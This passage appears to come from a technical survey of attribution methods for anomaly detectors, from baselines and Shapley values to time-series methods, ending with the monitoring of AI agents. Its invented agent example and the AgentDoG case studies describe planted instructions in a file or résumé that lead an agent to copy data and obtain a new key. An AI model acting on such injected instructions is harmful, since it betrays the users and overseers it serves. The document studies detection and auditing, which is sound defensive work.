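The all-zero baseline reproduces the detector's arithmetic, which helps someone checking the formula, but someone investigating an alert has little reason to compare the action with touching no files on a task that covers none. The typical action is a more natural baseline. With it, the 14 extra files get 7 points and task size gets −1, which offsets the two files that only reflect a slightly larger task. If the baseline is instead the action on a task of the same size, the 12 files outside the task get 6 points and task size gets none. This baseline usually suits a reviewer best, because it separates what the agent did from the situation it was in.

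A drawback of matching is that a matched feature always gets an attribution of zero. If the company suspects that someone has exaggerated the size of a task to hide an anomaly, a baseline with the same task size can't reveal the exaggeration. Choosing a baseline therefore requires deciding which features to treat as context.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a reporting checklist, argues that attributions should depend on the baseline, because each baseline corresponds to a different question. It considers this dependence a failure only when researchers don't state their baseline or present one result as the only correct one. The paper also cites earlier work in which integrated gradients could give most features different signs depending on whether the baseline was zero or an average. A reviewer who sees only "task size: −6" can't tell which baseline was used,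 so the alert should show that too.

### Several kinds of normal behaviour

Software often uses the average of normal data as the baseline. This works badly when there are several types of normal behaviour, because the average may not match any of them. Suppose an agent runs scheduled jobs at 1 a.m. and answers staff requests at 1 p.m., equally often, and a neural network detector takes the hour as an input. The average hour is 7 a.m., when the agent never works. An otherwise ordinary action at 7 a.m. scores 2 and raises an alert. The baseline has the same hour and the same score, so there is no difference to explain, and the hour gets an attribution of zero even though it caused the alert.

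Averaging the attributions instead of the baselines solves this problem. The hour gets all 8 points when the alert is compared with a normal action at 1 a.m., and also gets 8 when it is compared with one at 1 p.m., so the average is 8. Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, call the integrated-gradients version of this the expected integrated gradient. They show that it agrees with Shapley values as long as the model has no terms above second order.

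The averaged version can be unstable, though. When a flagged value lies in the middle of the normal range, some baselines are above it and some below, so their contributions cancel. Idé and Abe found this in a model of Boston house prices. For one district, integrated gradients with the average district as the baseline gave the number of rooms a large attribution, but almost all of it disappeared when they averaged over many baselines. Across ten random samples of 100 baseline districts, the standard deviation of the attribution to rooms was larger than the attribution itself.

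When an anomaly is compared only with similar data, the attribution depends heavily on which features are used to measure similarity. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) chooses the comparison set for SHAP with a weighted measure of similarity to the anomaly. In the invented example, the normal action closest to the flagged one in plain distance touches 18 files on an 18-file task. With that baseline, files touched and task size each get 3 points, as if the task had been suspiciously small. A search restricted to context features would have found the 12-file task.

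### Removing a feature that has a copy

A method that compares an alert with many normal actions also has to decide how to fill in a removed feature. The "interventional" and "observational" Shapley values from earlier use marginal and conditional removal, respectively. If S is the set of features that keep their flagged values, the two calculations are

marginal score(S) = average score with the other features drawn from all normal actions
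conditional score(S) = average score with the other features drawn given the flagged values in S

The difference is clearest when one feature is an exact copy of another. Suppose an invented detector computes

score = −7 + A

where A is the number of files an action deletes. A backup log records the same number as B, which the detector doesn't use. The average action deletes one file and the flagged action deletes nine, so the score rises from −6 to 2.

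Under marginal removal, changing B never affects the score, so A gets all 8 points and B gets none. Under conditional removal, knowing that B is 9 means that A must also be 9, so whichever feature comes first raises the expected score by 8 and the other adds nothing. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives each feature 4 points.

Conditional values depend on how many copies of a feature the company keeps. With nine copies of A, the only feature the detector uses would get 0.8 points. But if the company retrained the detector and it happened to use B instead of A, A and B would swap marginal values, while their conditional values would stay at 4 and 4. Choosing between marginal and conditional values is the earlier choice between values that are true to the model and values that are true to the data.

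According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two versions of a feature's Shapley value can differ by an arbitrary factor when features are perfectly correlated. A feature's Shapley value is therefore not fully defined until the researcher specifies how to remove features. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) similarly describes Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each choice of the distribution that fills in absent features.

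### Inputs that can't occur

Marginal removal can create inputs that never occur, such as an action that deletes nine files according to one log and one file according to the other. A neural network's output for such inputs is largely arbitrary. Suppose training produced this network instead:

score = −7 + A + c × max(0, A − B)

On every real action A equals B, so the last term is zero and the value of c makes no difference. The training data can't determine c, and two training runs could end with different values. But c strongly affects the marginal Shapley values. With a baseline of one deleted file, A gets 8 + 4c points and B gets −4c:

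| Invented network | Score of the flagged action | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| c = 5 | 2 | 28 | −20 |
| c = −2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The attributions correctly describe how each network would respond to contradictory logs. They mislead only if the reviewer thinks they describe how the network handles real actions. Gradients can mislead in the same way, because the slope for A measures the effect of changing A while B stays fixed.

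Anomaly detectors are especially prone to this problem. *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection* (Tritscher, Krause and Hotho, 2023) illustrates it with two photographs. Covering a dog with average pixel values removes the evidence a classifier uses to identify it. Covering the bent wires in a picture of a wire mesh with average pixel values leaves a smudge where there should be a grid. The smudge is also abnormal, so the anomaly score may stay high even though every faulty pixel is gone, and the attribution method may miss the fault. Filling the gap from the most similar normal photograph doesn't fully solve this, because the wires don't line up at the edges of the patch.

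Conditional removal avoids impossible inputs but is much harder to compute, because it requires the distribution of the missing features for every set of known ones. The most direct approach is to look up normal actions that share the known values, but an alert is unusual almost by definition, so very few may match. In the invented example, the excess has a standard deviation of 4 files, so an excess of 12 is three standard deviations. If the excess follows a bell curve, only about one normal action in 740 on a 12-file task touches 24 files or more.

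The company therefore has to model the missing values. Assuming that all features follow bell curves gives simple formulas, but the assumption is often wrong for counts and yes-or-no features. A second neural network could learn the distribution, but its errors would affect the attributions and would probably be largest for unusual actions. One method covered in *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection* avoids the extra model because its detector, a form of principal component analysis, already contains a probability distribution. However, detectors based on principal component analysis performed considerably worse than others on the review's fraud data.

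### Blaming the normal sensor

Correlated features can mislead a reviewer even when the inputs are realistic. *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (Blum, Fang and Freytag, 2025) studies systems that use Shapley values to find the faulty sensor. In some cases with two correlated sensors, where only the second was anomalous, the Shapley test also flagged the first, with a probability that approached one as the anomaly grew.

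A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose two sensors normally have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The anomaly score is the squared distance from normal, adjusted for the correlation:

score = (x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19

If only one sensor is known, the score is the square of its reading. If the first sensor reads 0, which is normal, and the second reads 4, the first alone scores 0, the second alone scores 16, and both together score about 84. The first sensor's Shapley value is the average of 0 (when it comes first) and 68 (when it comes second), or 34. If the second sensor read 8 instead, this value would be 136. As the second reading grows, the first sensor's Shapley value will eventually exceed any fixed threshold for blaming a sensor, even though the first sensor still reads 0.

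The normal sensor gets these points because its reading makes the other sensor's reading so improbable. Crediting it is reasonable, much like crediting task size in the invented alert, but it gives the wrong answer to an engineer who wants to know which sensor to replace.

Blum and colleagues found that a test based on a single fixed term of the Shapley calculation kept the false-blame probability reasonably small in these cases. In the simplified example, the change from adding each sensor first would be 0 for the normal sensor and 16 for the faulty one. When sensors were independent, this test was exactly as accurate as the full Shapley calculation and took less computation. *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization* (2026), a follow-up with mathematically optimal classifiers, shows that the Shapley test is strictly worse than the single-term test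 for some strongly correlated pairs and strictly better for others, depending on the sign of the correlation. An engineer would therefore have to know how the sensors are related before choosing a test.

### Choosing which output to explain

The comparison also depends on whether the method explains log-odds or probability, and this choice matters most for extreme alerts. If the agent in the invented alert had touched 40 files instead of 24, the score would be 10. Removing the new credential would still lower the score by 2, but the probability would fall by only 0.03 percentage points, compared with 38 for the original alert. A reviewer who saw only the change in probability might ignore the credential when the predicted probability is closest to 1. Log-odds are usually the safer choice for listing everything that counts towards an alert.

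Some detectors predict what should have happened, and the anomaly is the gap between the prediction and the observation. Idé and Abe prove that, for regression models, LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values give attributions that don't depend on this gap, even when an analyst applies the methods to the gap itself. They call such methods deviation-agnostic.

Let f(x) be the model's prediction from the inputs x, and let y be the observed value. The analyst wants to divide the difference f(x) − y among the inputs.

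- Integrated gradients use slopes. Changing an input doesn't change y, so the slope of f(x) − y is the same as the slope of f(x).
- Shapley values use differences between averages with and without a feature. Both averages contain −y, which cancels.
- Subtracting y from all the outputs that LIME fits only shifts the intercept of its linear model, and the coefficients stay the same.

Suppose a model predicts that an agent will touch as many files as its task covers. The table shows three actions on a 12-file task, with a 10-file task as the baseline.

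| Files touched (invented) | Predicted minus observed | Integrated gradients or Shapley value for task size | LIME coefficient | Correction to task size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | −12 | 2 | 1 | +12 |
| 12 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 | −12 |

The standard methods explain why the model predicted 12 files instead of 10, so they return the same numbers whether the agent touched far too many files, the expected number or none. Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021) note in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation* that LIME in effect assumes the model is always right.

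### Correcting the inputs instead

The last column of the table shows the alternative, likelihood compensation. It looks for the smallest change to the inputs that would make the observation normal. If the task had covered 12 more files, touching 24 would have been unremarkable. The method chooses a correction δ for each input to minimise

(y − f(x + δ))² / (2σ²) + (λ/2) × (sum of δ²) + ν × (sum of |δ|)

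The first term is small when the corrected prediction matches the observation, and σ² is the usual variance of the prediction error. The other two terms are ridge and lasso penalties, which keep the corrections small and limit them to a few inputs. For the first action in the table, with σ² = 16, λ = 0.01 and ν = 0, the correction to task size shrinks from 12 to about 10.3. A program finds the corrections step by step, using slopes estimated from the model's outputs. It stops when the gap has closed or, without the penalties, when small changes no longer affect the prediction.

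This method needs no baseline and no training data, which matters for a company that can only query a vendor's model. But it needs an estimate of σ², and the user has to set the penalties by hand.

Idé and Abe first tested likelihood compensation on an artificial function, using two points with identical inputs but opposite deviations. It was the only method that distinguished them. On the Boston house prices, LIME gave the number of rooms a positive value for the most anomalous district, because more rooms generally mean higher prices. Likelihood compensation gave it a negative correction, because the district had rather too many rooms for its low price. In California data, the most anomalous area had an unusually large average household, but household size hardly affects house prices, so every method that used the model was right to give it almost no attribution.

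The standard methods were of some use for finding the relevant features. Idé and Abe compared the top quarter of features from each method with those from their own method, likelihood compensation, for the five most anomalous cases in each of three datasets. On average, LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values shared 67% to 100% of these features with likelihood compensation, but the signs matched only 48% to 86% of the time. These figures measure agreement with likelihood compensation, not accuracy, since nobody knew the true causes of the anomalies.

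Their most persuasive case is an office building in India, where a commercial tool predicted hourly electricity use from the weather and the calendar. Two periods in October stood out as anomalous. Likelihood compensation attributed the anomalies to the time of day and the Saturday and Sunday indicators, which meant that weekday electricity use had resembled weekend use. Both periods included national holidays that were missing from the model's calendar. LIME showed little beyond the ordinary weekly pattern. Idé and Abe couldn't run integrated gradients or Shapley values because they had neither a baseline nor the training data.

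This result covers one building and one month, and the evidence that the corrections were useful is favourable comments from professionals on a project with IBM, which employs the researchers and sells the method as a product. The result is still instructive because the real reason, a holiday, wasn't among the model's inputs, so the method couldn't identify it, but the corrections were close enough for a person to guess it.

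Likelihood compensation can also mislead, because it attributes the whole gap to the inputs. In the invented model, the only input is task size, so the method's only possible correction is a larger task size. But the agent may have touched 12 files it should have left alone.

### Why classifiers are different

The proofs don't directly apply to a classifier whose output is the anomaly score. In the invented logistic regression, the number of files touched is a feature, not an outside observation. If the agent touches 12 files instead of 24, the score and the attribution to files touched both fall by 6.

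The same happens in the regression model if the analyst treats the observed value as another input. The predicted-minus-observed gap is 0 for a typical action that touches 10 files on a 10-file task, and −12 for the flagged action. Task size contributes +2 to this change and files touched contributes −14. Multiplying both by −0.5 gives −1 and 7, which are the logistic regression's attributions relative to the typical action. Idé and Abe's result holds because they divide the gap among the model's inputs only and leave out the observed value's share.

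The cancellation of y, the number of files touched, also depends on explaining the plain difference rather than the squared gap. With 24 files touched, moving from a 10-file to a 12-file task reduces the squared gap from 196 to 144, so task size gets an attribution of −52. With 12 files touched, the same move reduces the squared gap from 4 to 0, so task size gets −4.

Detectors that estimate the probability of an action, such as the Pittsburgh system for hospital orders, fall in between. The attributions change sign depending on whether the doctor gave or withheld a drug, because one choice is improbable exactly when the other is probable. But they explain only the prediction, not why the doctor made that choice.

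Autoencoders raise the same issue. These neural networks compress an input and then try to reconstruct it, which they do poorly for inputs unlike their training data. The anomaly score is the total reconstruction error. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (Antwarg, Miller and colleagues, 2019) takes the features with the largest errors and uses KernelSHAP to explain the reconstructed value of each. Because the Shapley values explain the reconstructed value rather than the error, the method then compares that value with the observed one to determine which features contributed to the anomaly and which offset it. Suppose a prescription contains far more painkillers than the autoencoder reconstructs. Features that lowered the reconstructed amount, perhaps the absence of other illnesses, contributed to the anomaly, while features that raised it, perhaps a recent car accident,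 offset it.

### Tests with known answers

Tritscher and colleagues tested several attribution methods on anomalies whose relevant features experts had marked. One dataset came from a business simulation in which participants committed fraud. The researchers trained an autoencoder on 32,337 normal financial records, then used the attribution methods to explain 86 fraudulent ones. For the other dataset, they trained a different neural network on 264 photographs of normal wire mesh and tested it on 57 photographs of faulty mesh.

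*Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection* calculates an AUC for each anomaly, here the probability that a marked feature gets a higher attribution than an unmarked one. The table shows the averages.

| Method | Baseline | Fraud | Wire mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Average of normal data | 74.4% | 64.5% |
| SHAP | Zeros | 82.1% | 67.8% |
| SHAP | Nearest normal example | 56.0% | 66.8% |
| SHAP | Optimised | 88.6% | 57.7% |
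| Integrated gradients | Average of normal data | 78.8% | 64.1% |
| Integrated gradients | Zeros | 84.4% | 67.5% |
| Integrated gradients | Nearest normal example | 54.9% | 70.5% |
| Integrated gradients | Optimised | 90.8% | 96.2% |
| LIME | Average of normal data | 75.7% | 56.6% |
| Gradient × input | Implicitly zero | 88.1% | 76.5% |

On the fraud data, the choice of baseline mattered far more than the choice between SHAP and integrated gradients. With the same baseline, the two methods differed by at most five points, while changing the baseline shifted each method's results by more than 30. Using the nearest normal example as the baseline gave the worst results, possibly because that record resembles the fraud in some of the features that make it suspicious, as the 18-file task did in the invented example.

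Gradient × input did well on both datasets, even though it fails completely on a saturated score like that of the two-sign detector. This failure evidently didn't matter much here, but the test covers only one detector per dataset, and the researchers chose detectors and data with high detection accuracy. Results also varied widely between frauds, with standard deviations of 11 to 17 points for most methods in the table. Random numbers scored only 22.7% on the fraud data instead of the expected 50%, which suggests that something in the set-up favoured some features over others. The comparisons between methods are probably more reliable than the absolute figures.

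The researchers also tried a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to anomaly detectors. An autoencoder's score compares the input with its reconstruction, and this version treats the input as a constant in that comparison. It reached 65.3% on the fraud data. Letting the attribution pass through both the input and the reconstruction raised the figure to 88.0%, but the attributions no longer preserved the total score. Treating the input as a constant resembles the problem in Idé and Abe's proofs, where the observed value drops out because the method holds it fixed.

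The optimised baseline looks like the best choice for integrated gradients. It is an input close to the anomaly but scored as normal by the detector, and it is found by a search. When SHAP keeps some features at their flagged values, the search changes only the others. SHAP may need thousands of these inputs for one alert, which takes a lot of computing. With fewer than 500 features, a shortcut keeps one feature at a time at its flagged value and averages the results.

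But when Tritscher and colleagues looked at the optimised pictures of wire mesh, they couldn't distinguish them from the faulty originals. The search had made tiny changes to the pixels, mostly near the faults, that lowered the detector's score without straightening the bent wires. The attributions therefore marked the right places, which explains the 96.2%, but a reviewer who asked to see the "normal" picture for comparison would get one with the same faults.

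## Attributing an alert to earlier steps

A detector raises an alert at one step of a trajectory, but the reasons for it may lie in earlier steps. In the invented example, the detector counts files over five steps, and the flagged agent touched its 24 files unevenly across them. The table assumes that the agent touched two files in each step before these five, which is also the baseline rate, since the typical action has 10 files over five steps.

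| Invented trajectory | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files touched | 3 | 3 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| New credential used | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Points for files | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Points for credential | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Score after the step | −6.5 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The alert fires at step 5, where the new credential lifts the score from 0, exactly on the threshold, to 2. Step 3 contributed the most, with 6 points. (The remaining −1 for task size belongs to no step, because the company set the task before the agent started.)

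Neither of these steps necessarily caused the harm. Suppose one of the three files the agent opened at step 2 contained planted instructions to copy a folder and obtain a new key. Step 2 then set off everything that followed, but it gets only half a point, the same as the harmless step 1. Attribution can lead the reviewer from step 5 back to step 3, but tracing the harm back to step 2 takes a different kind of evidence.

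### What a recurrent network remembers

Dividing the points among steps is easy here because the count is a plain sum. A recurrent network reads the steps one at a time and carries forward a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes what came before. Take an invented detector whose hidden state is a single number that starts at zero:

hidden state = previous hidden state + files touched in this step − 2
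score = −7 + 0.5 × hidden state + 2 × (new credential)

After the five steps the hidden state is 14 and the score is 2, as before. An ordinary attribution method applied to step 5 changes only that step's inputs and keeps the previous hidden state fixed. The two files at that step match the baseline and get 0 points, and the new credential gets 2. The baseline's score is now 0, so these attributions add up to the whole difference between the two scores and pass a completeness check. But the baseline's score now includes the 7 points from earlier steps, so the alert looks to the reviewer as if it were only about the new credential.

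Bento and colleagues point out that earlier work on predicting deaths in intensive care explained a recurrent network in this way. An alternative is to treat the hidden state as one more feature. In the example it would get 7 points, so the reviewer would learn that the history mattered but not which part of it. TimeSHAP, the method Bento and colleagues propose, instead changes the whole sequence and reruns the network on it from the beginning.

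### How TimeSHAP divides a sequence

TimeSHAP lays out the sequence as a grid, with a row for each feature and a column for each event. To switch off a feature or an event, it replaces the values in that row or column with averages from the training data. KernelSHAP's regression then estimates Shapley values for the rows or for the columns. In the invented detector, the five events get 0.5, 0.5, 6, 0 and 2, while the two features, files and credential, get 7 and 2. Both sets add up to 9, the rise from −7 to 2.

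Attributions to single cells, such as the files at step 3, are harder to compute because there are so many cells. TimeSHAP first finds the events and features with large attributions, then gives separate values only to the cells where these events and features meet and groups the rest. In an example with 60 events and 10 features, where two events and three features are important, this reduces 600 cells to 13 groups.

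Long histories need a shortcut even for events, because exact Shapley values for a sequence of l events take 2^l evaluations. TimeSHAP splits the sequence into an older and a more recent block and calculates

value of older block = ½ × [output(older only) − output(neither)] + ½ × [output(both) − output(recent only)]

At first the recent block contains only the latest event. The program moves the boundary back one event at a time until the older block's value is close enough to zero, then treats the older block as a single event. This takes only a few evaluations per boundary. However, the older block's value can be close to zero even when individual events in it are important. An old event that raises the output by 0.3 and another that lowers it by 0.3 could cancel, and the reviewer would see neither.

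### The account-takeover study

Bento and colleagues tested the method at Feedzai, a company that builds fraud detection systems, on a recurrent network trained to detect account takeovers, in which a criminal gains access to someone's bank account. The data contained about 20 million events, roughly 70% logins, 20% transactions and 10% changes to account settings. On the test data, the network caught 79.9% of the frauds and falsely flagged 0.89% of legitimate cases. It outputs a score between 0 and 1, so the study's attributions are measured on that scale, not in log-odds.

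On 1,000 flagged sequences, pruning with a tolerance of 0.025 had the following effect:

| | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of events | 138.5 | 14 |
| Mean number of events | 182.1 | 32.9 |
| Longest sequence | 2,187 | 1,130 |
| Sequences short enough for exact Shapley values | 10.0% | 58.3% |
| Variation between runs, relative to the mean | 1.71 | 0.98 |

The paper's headline claim that sequences can shrink to 10% of their length is true of the median, but the mean is 18%. Pruning also made the attributions more stable, although their standard deviation over ten runs was still about as large as the average attribution. This may be partly because some attributions were close to zero.

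The latest event contributed 0.28 on average, or 41% of the output, and earlier events contributed the other 59%. Most of the earlier contributions came from the four events just before the latest one, but some sequences had important events as far as 20 places back. Individual alerts can differ greatly from these averages. In one sequence of 286 events, with an output of 0.84, the latest transaction contributed 0.001. The largest contributions were 0.48 for a change of account settings four events earlier and 0.24 for the transaction just before the latest one. A login and another transaction lay between them. Fraud analysts know this pattern of changing the settings, logging in and then moving money well from stolen accounts. The earlier events were already enough to raise the alert, so an analyst who looked only at the latest transaction would have found very little to explain it.

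The customer's age had one of the highest average attributions, at 0.090, compared with 0.29 for the transaction type and 0.092 for the event type. This led Bento and colleagues to suspect that the detector might treat older customers unfairly. A later bias audit compared error rates and found a higher rate of false alerts among older customers, though the paper gives no figures for the difference. The attribution alone couldn't have shown that the detector was unfair, because older people are also more often victims of this kind of fraud, and a detector may use age for that reason.

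Two other features received zero attribution in every sequence, and each had the same value throughout the data, which is useful for a developer to know. The study's only other support for TimeSHAP is that its results matched what analysts expected. That would also happen if TimeSHAP produced plausible but incorrect explanations of how the detector works.

### A new explanation every five minutes

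The bank study explained one prediction per sequence. Many detectors produce a score at every step, and each score has its own attributions to all the steps before it. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) tried 14 attribution methods on a network that estimates every five minutes whether an intensive-care patient's circulation will fail within the next 12 hours. A seven-day stay has 2,016 steps with 231 features each, so a single prediction comes with a map of 465,696 attributions. Yadav and Subbian compared the maps for pairs of neighbouring steps in two patients who were in circulatory failure at the time.

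The gradient, SHAP and occlusion methods each produced considerably different attribution maps for times only five minutes apart, although the patients' condition could hardly have changed that quickly. The gradient and SHAP methods also gave almost no attribution to the hours before the current step.

Yadav and Subbian count both results as failures of the methods. The first may be a failure, but a network can itself respond erratically to small changes, and an accurate map would then be erratic too. The blank maps may also be accurate, because the latest lactate and blood pressure readings are strong evidence of whether a patient's circulation is failing, and the network may have relied on them. With only two patients and no known correct answer, we can't decide between these possibilities.

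Their third finding is that with occlusion, ablation (removing one value at a time) and permutation, later observations could influence the attributions in the map for a given moment. The network has a mask that is supposed to keep later data out of earlier predictions, so either the mask is imperfect or the leak comes from the way the software computes the attributions. In both cases, the reviewer would see an alert partly explained by things that hadn't happened yet. For an agent's trajectory, a simple precaution is to delete everything after the alert before running the attribution method.

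They also found no clear way to combine the maps into one account of how a failure developed. The invented example shows why adding them up doesn't work. The 14 files from step 3 stay in the five-step count until step 7, so they add 6 points to each of five successive scores, or 30 in total. The new credential adds its 2 points only once. The files therefore count 15 times as much as the credential in the sum, compared with three times as much in the alert itself, only because they stay in the detector's count for longer. Averaging the five maps gives the same 15-to-1 ratio.

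Yadav and Subbian favour methods that learn a mask (a set of numbers that determines how much of each value to keep) and penalise abrupt changes in it from one step to the next. These masks are easier to read, but the penalty makes them smooth whether or not the network's behaviour is smooth, so their smoothness isn't evidence that they are accurate.

### Direct effects and effects passed on

A step can affect the score directly, or it can change what happens in later steps, which then affect the score. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that common attribution methods confuse the two. It uses models small enough to check by hand. There are only two steps, and the second partly repeats the first:

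x₂ = δ × x₁ + noise

The first model computes β × x₂, so step 1 matters only through its effect on step 2. The second computes β × x₂ + γ × x₁, which adds a direct effect. The third computes β × x₂ + γ × (x₂ − δ × x₁) and runs on data without noise, where the term in parentheses is always zero, so its output matches the first model's on every input that can occur. The table gives the attribution to step 1.

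| Method | Only through step 2 (correct: 0) | Also directly (correct: not 0) | Direct term always zero (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime (another Shapley method for time series) | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE (LIME for time series) | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

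Only ShapTime clearly confuses direct effects with passed-on ones. The paper also counts TS-MULE's 0.01 as a failure, though sampling error could easily produce a number that small. KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP and the gradient methods get the first two models right, so the results don't support the claim that such methods generally confuse the two kinds of effect. Every method fails on the third model because of impossible inputs, the same problem that arises with the two deletion logs that always agree.

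Filling in removed values realistically also has drawbacks. Observational Shapley values would avoid the third model's impossible inputs, but they would give step 1 credit even in the first model, because knowing step 1 helps to predict step 2. A method could instead remove one step at a time and draw a plausible value for it given all the others. This would give the correct answer for all three models, but it would share occlusion's weakness when steps can replace each other.

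The paper's standard of correctness, under which the right answer is zero, suits someone who wants to know which steps the model reads, but a reviewer who wants to know where the trouble started needs the effects passed on through later steps. The planted instructions at step 2 raised the invented score almost entirely by changing what the agent did at steps 3 and 5, and a method that met the paper's standard would leave this out.

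### How to cut up the record

All these methods divide the score among units, and the choice of units changes the result. Suppose a detector scores −6 for a trajectory with no warning signs and 2 for a trajectory with any number of them, and that steps 1, 2 and 3 each contain one. As separate units, each step gets a third of the 8-point difference, or about 2.7 points. If the software treats steps 1 and 2 as one block, the block gets 4 points and step 3 gets the other 4, so step 3 appears to matter more although the agent and the detector haven't changed.

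Individual steps are sometimes the wrong unit for attribution. In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026) built a small network by hand to distinguish slow waves, at around 1 cycle per second, from fast ones, at around 4. It has one filter that passes the slow waves and another that passes the fast ones. When they applied integrated gradients to the individual time points, the method highlighted some of them at regular intervals, which does not show how the network works. When they expressed the same signal as a sum of frequencies and attributed the output to those, all of the attribution went to 1 cycle per second for a slow wave and to 4 for a fast one. Similarly, if an agent copied one harmless-looking file every hour, a detector might flag the regularity, but attribution scores for individual steps would not reveal it.

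The method is integrated gradients with frequencies as coordinates. The conversion from time points to frequencies is linear, so the path from the baseline stays the same and the attributions add up to the same total, but they divide it among frequencies instead of time points. Users have to choose the coordinates, so they need some idea beforehand of what the detector might respond to.

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses both the choice of units and the choice of filler. Its main application is the electrocardiogram, where cardiologists already divide each heartbeat into named regions, such as the sharp spike of the QRS complex. GRAIL uses these regions as units. When it removes one, it fills the gap with a new stretch of signal generated by a statistical model of plausible shapes, rather than with a flat line or an average, so the result still looks like a heartbeat.

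GRAIL divides the model's log-odds with Owen values, a version of Shapley values that averages only over orders in which the members of a group stay together. In the example with three warning signs, if steps 1 and 2 form a group, the Owen values are 2, 2 and 4. The members' values always add up to the group's value, so a reviewer can look inside a group without getting a different total. Step 3's value still depends on how the steps are grouped, so GRAIL takes the groups from an expert.

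Facts about the patient can also be units. In a model that detects thickened heart muscle, age had an average absolute attribution of 1.66, compared with 1.43 for the QRS complex, and was the most important unit for 62.5% of heartbeats. As with the customer's age in the bank example, this is worth knowing because a cardiologist would expect the evidence to be mainly in the QRS complex.

Menadjiev and colleagues removed each unit and measured how well the ranking of units matched the resulting changes in the model's output. They did this with GRAIL's regenerated signals and with a cruder replacement not designed to be realistic. A perfect match would score 1.

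| Data and kind of removal | GRAIL | Best of 12 other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial signals, regenerated | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| Artificial signals, crude replacement | −0.18 | 0.57 |
| Heartbeats, regenerated | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Heartbeats, crude replacement | 0.37 | 0.52 |

GRAIL scores best when the test removes evidence in GRAIL's own way, but not when it uses the crude replacement. The paper claims that GRAIL still scores best on real data under the other methods' kind of removal, but eight of the 12 other methods scored higher on the heartbeats. The case for GRAIL therefore depends on whether its regenerated signals are realistic. The paper's own check is not very reassuring, because real observations fell within the generator's predicted ranges less often than they should have, and the mismatch was worst on the data where GRAIL scored best. Explaining one heartbeat takes about 18 seconds.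 A version roughly a thousand times faster scored only 0.56 on heartbeats, against 0.87 for the full method in the same comparison. Nobody has yet tested whether the explanations help cardiologists.

An agent's trajectory has no equivalent of the QRS complex. A company could group its steps into subtasks such as searching, editing and testing, but two people might draw the boundaries differently.

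### Which step led to the agent's action

For AI agents, researchers have mostly asked a slightly different question, namely which earlier steps led the agent to take a particular action. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDoG*, trained small language models to label trajectories as safe or unsafe, and added a method for tracing an action back through the record. A language model gives a probability to any piece of text, including the text of an action, so the method can measure how much each step raises that probability:

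points for step i = ln P(action | steps 1 to i) − ln P(action | steps 1 to i − 1)

If the probability that the agent asks for a new key rises from 1% after step 1 to 20% after step 2, step 2 gets ln 20, or about 3 points. The points for all the steps add up to the total change in the logarithm of the probability, so the method has completeness. It amounts to a Shapley calculation that uses only the order in which the steps happened. If step 4 repeats an instruction from step 2, step 2 gets all the credit. Removing one step at a time would give both steps close to zero.

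The method then scores the importance of each sentence within the top-ranked steps. The score is the amount by which deleting the sentence lowers the action's log-probability, plus a measure of how probable the action is when that sentence is the model's only context.

These points describe how predictable the action was to the model that calculates them. They don't explain an alert. In the paper, that model is usually the AgentDoG detector rather than the agent that acted, so the points reflect the agent's own reasons only to the extent that the two models respond to the same things.

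The evidence consists of three case studies. In one of them, a job applicant had hidden an instruction in a résumé, and the method gave the highest points to the hidden sentence. In another, an agent recommended buying shares after it took a sarcastic customer comment for praise, and the method picked out the comment's positive phrases. *AgentDoG* reports no accuracy for locating steps. (The 82% it reports for risk sources is the share of trajectories in which the detector named the right type of source, such as a malicious user, which is a different task.)

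The third case compares the trained detector with the model it started from. A user asked an agent to send money to a contact named Zhang Wei, and the agent guessed which of three people with that name was meant. The trained detector gave the step with the guess 0.40 points. The original model gave that step −0.26 and a log entry confirming the payment −0.20. *AgentDoG* concludes that the original model wrongly attributed the decision to the log. But −0.20 means that the log made the action slightly less probable, and the log ranks above the guess only because the guess scored even lower. Since the log comes before the action, the action also seems to be the agent's closing message that it had sent the money. A confirmation of payment would be a good reason for that message.

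### What counts as the correct step

TrajAD trained a model to name the first faulty step, which the researchers knew because they had introduced the fault themselves. For real trajectories, someone has to decide which step matters, and that depends on the question being asked. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cancels a flight reservation. If an auditor asks which rule allowed the cancellation, the answer is a clause in the company's policy, but if the auditor asks where the reservation number came from, the answer is the customer's first message. A method that returns only one "most important" step can't answer both questions.

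Their benchmark, A3Bench, has 1,396 questions about simulated trajectories, covering the policy behind an action, the origin of a value, the spread of an earlier failure, or the source of unsafe behaviour. The correct answer is the step where the relevant basis for the action first took effect. GPT-5.6 drafted the answers and people checked them. Even with precise questions and a written definition, at least one reviewer flagged 17.6% of the questions because another step was also a plausible source. The reviewers then agreed on one answer for each.

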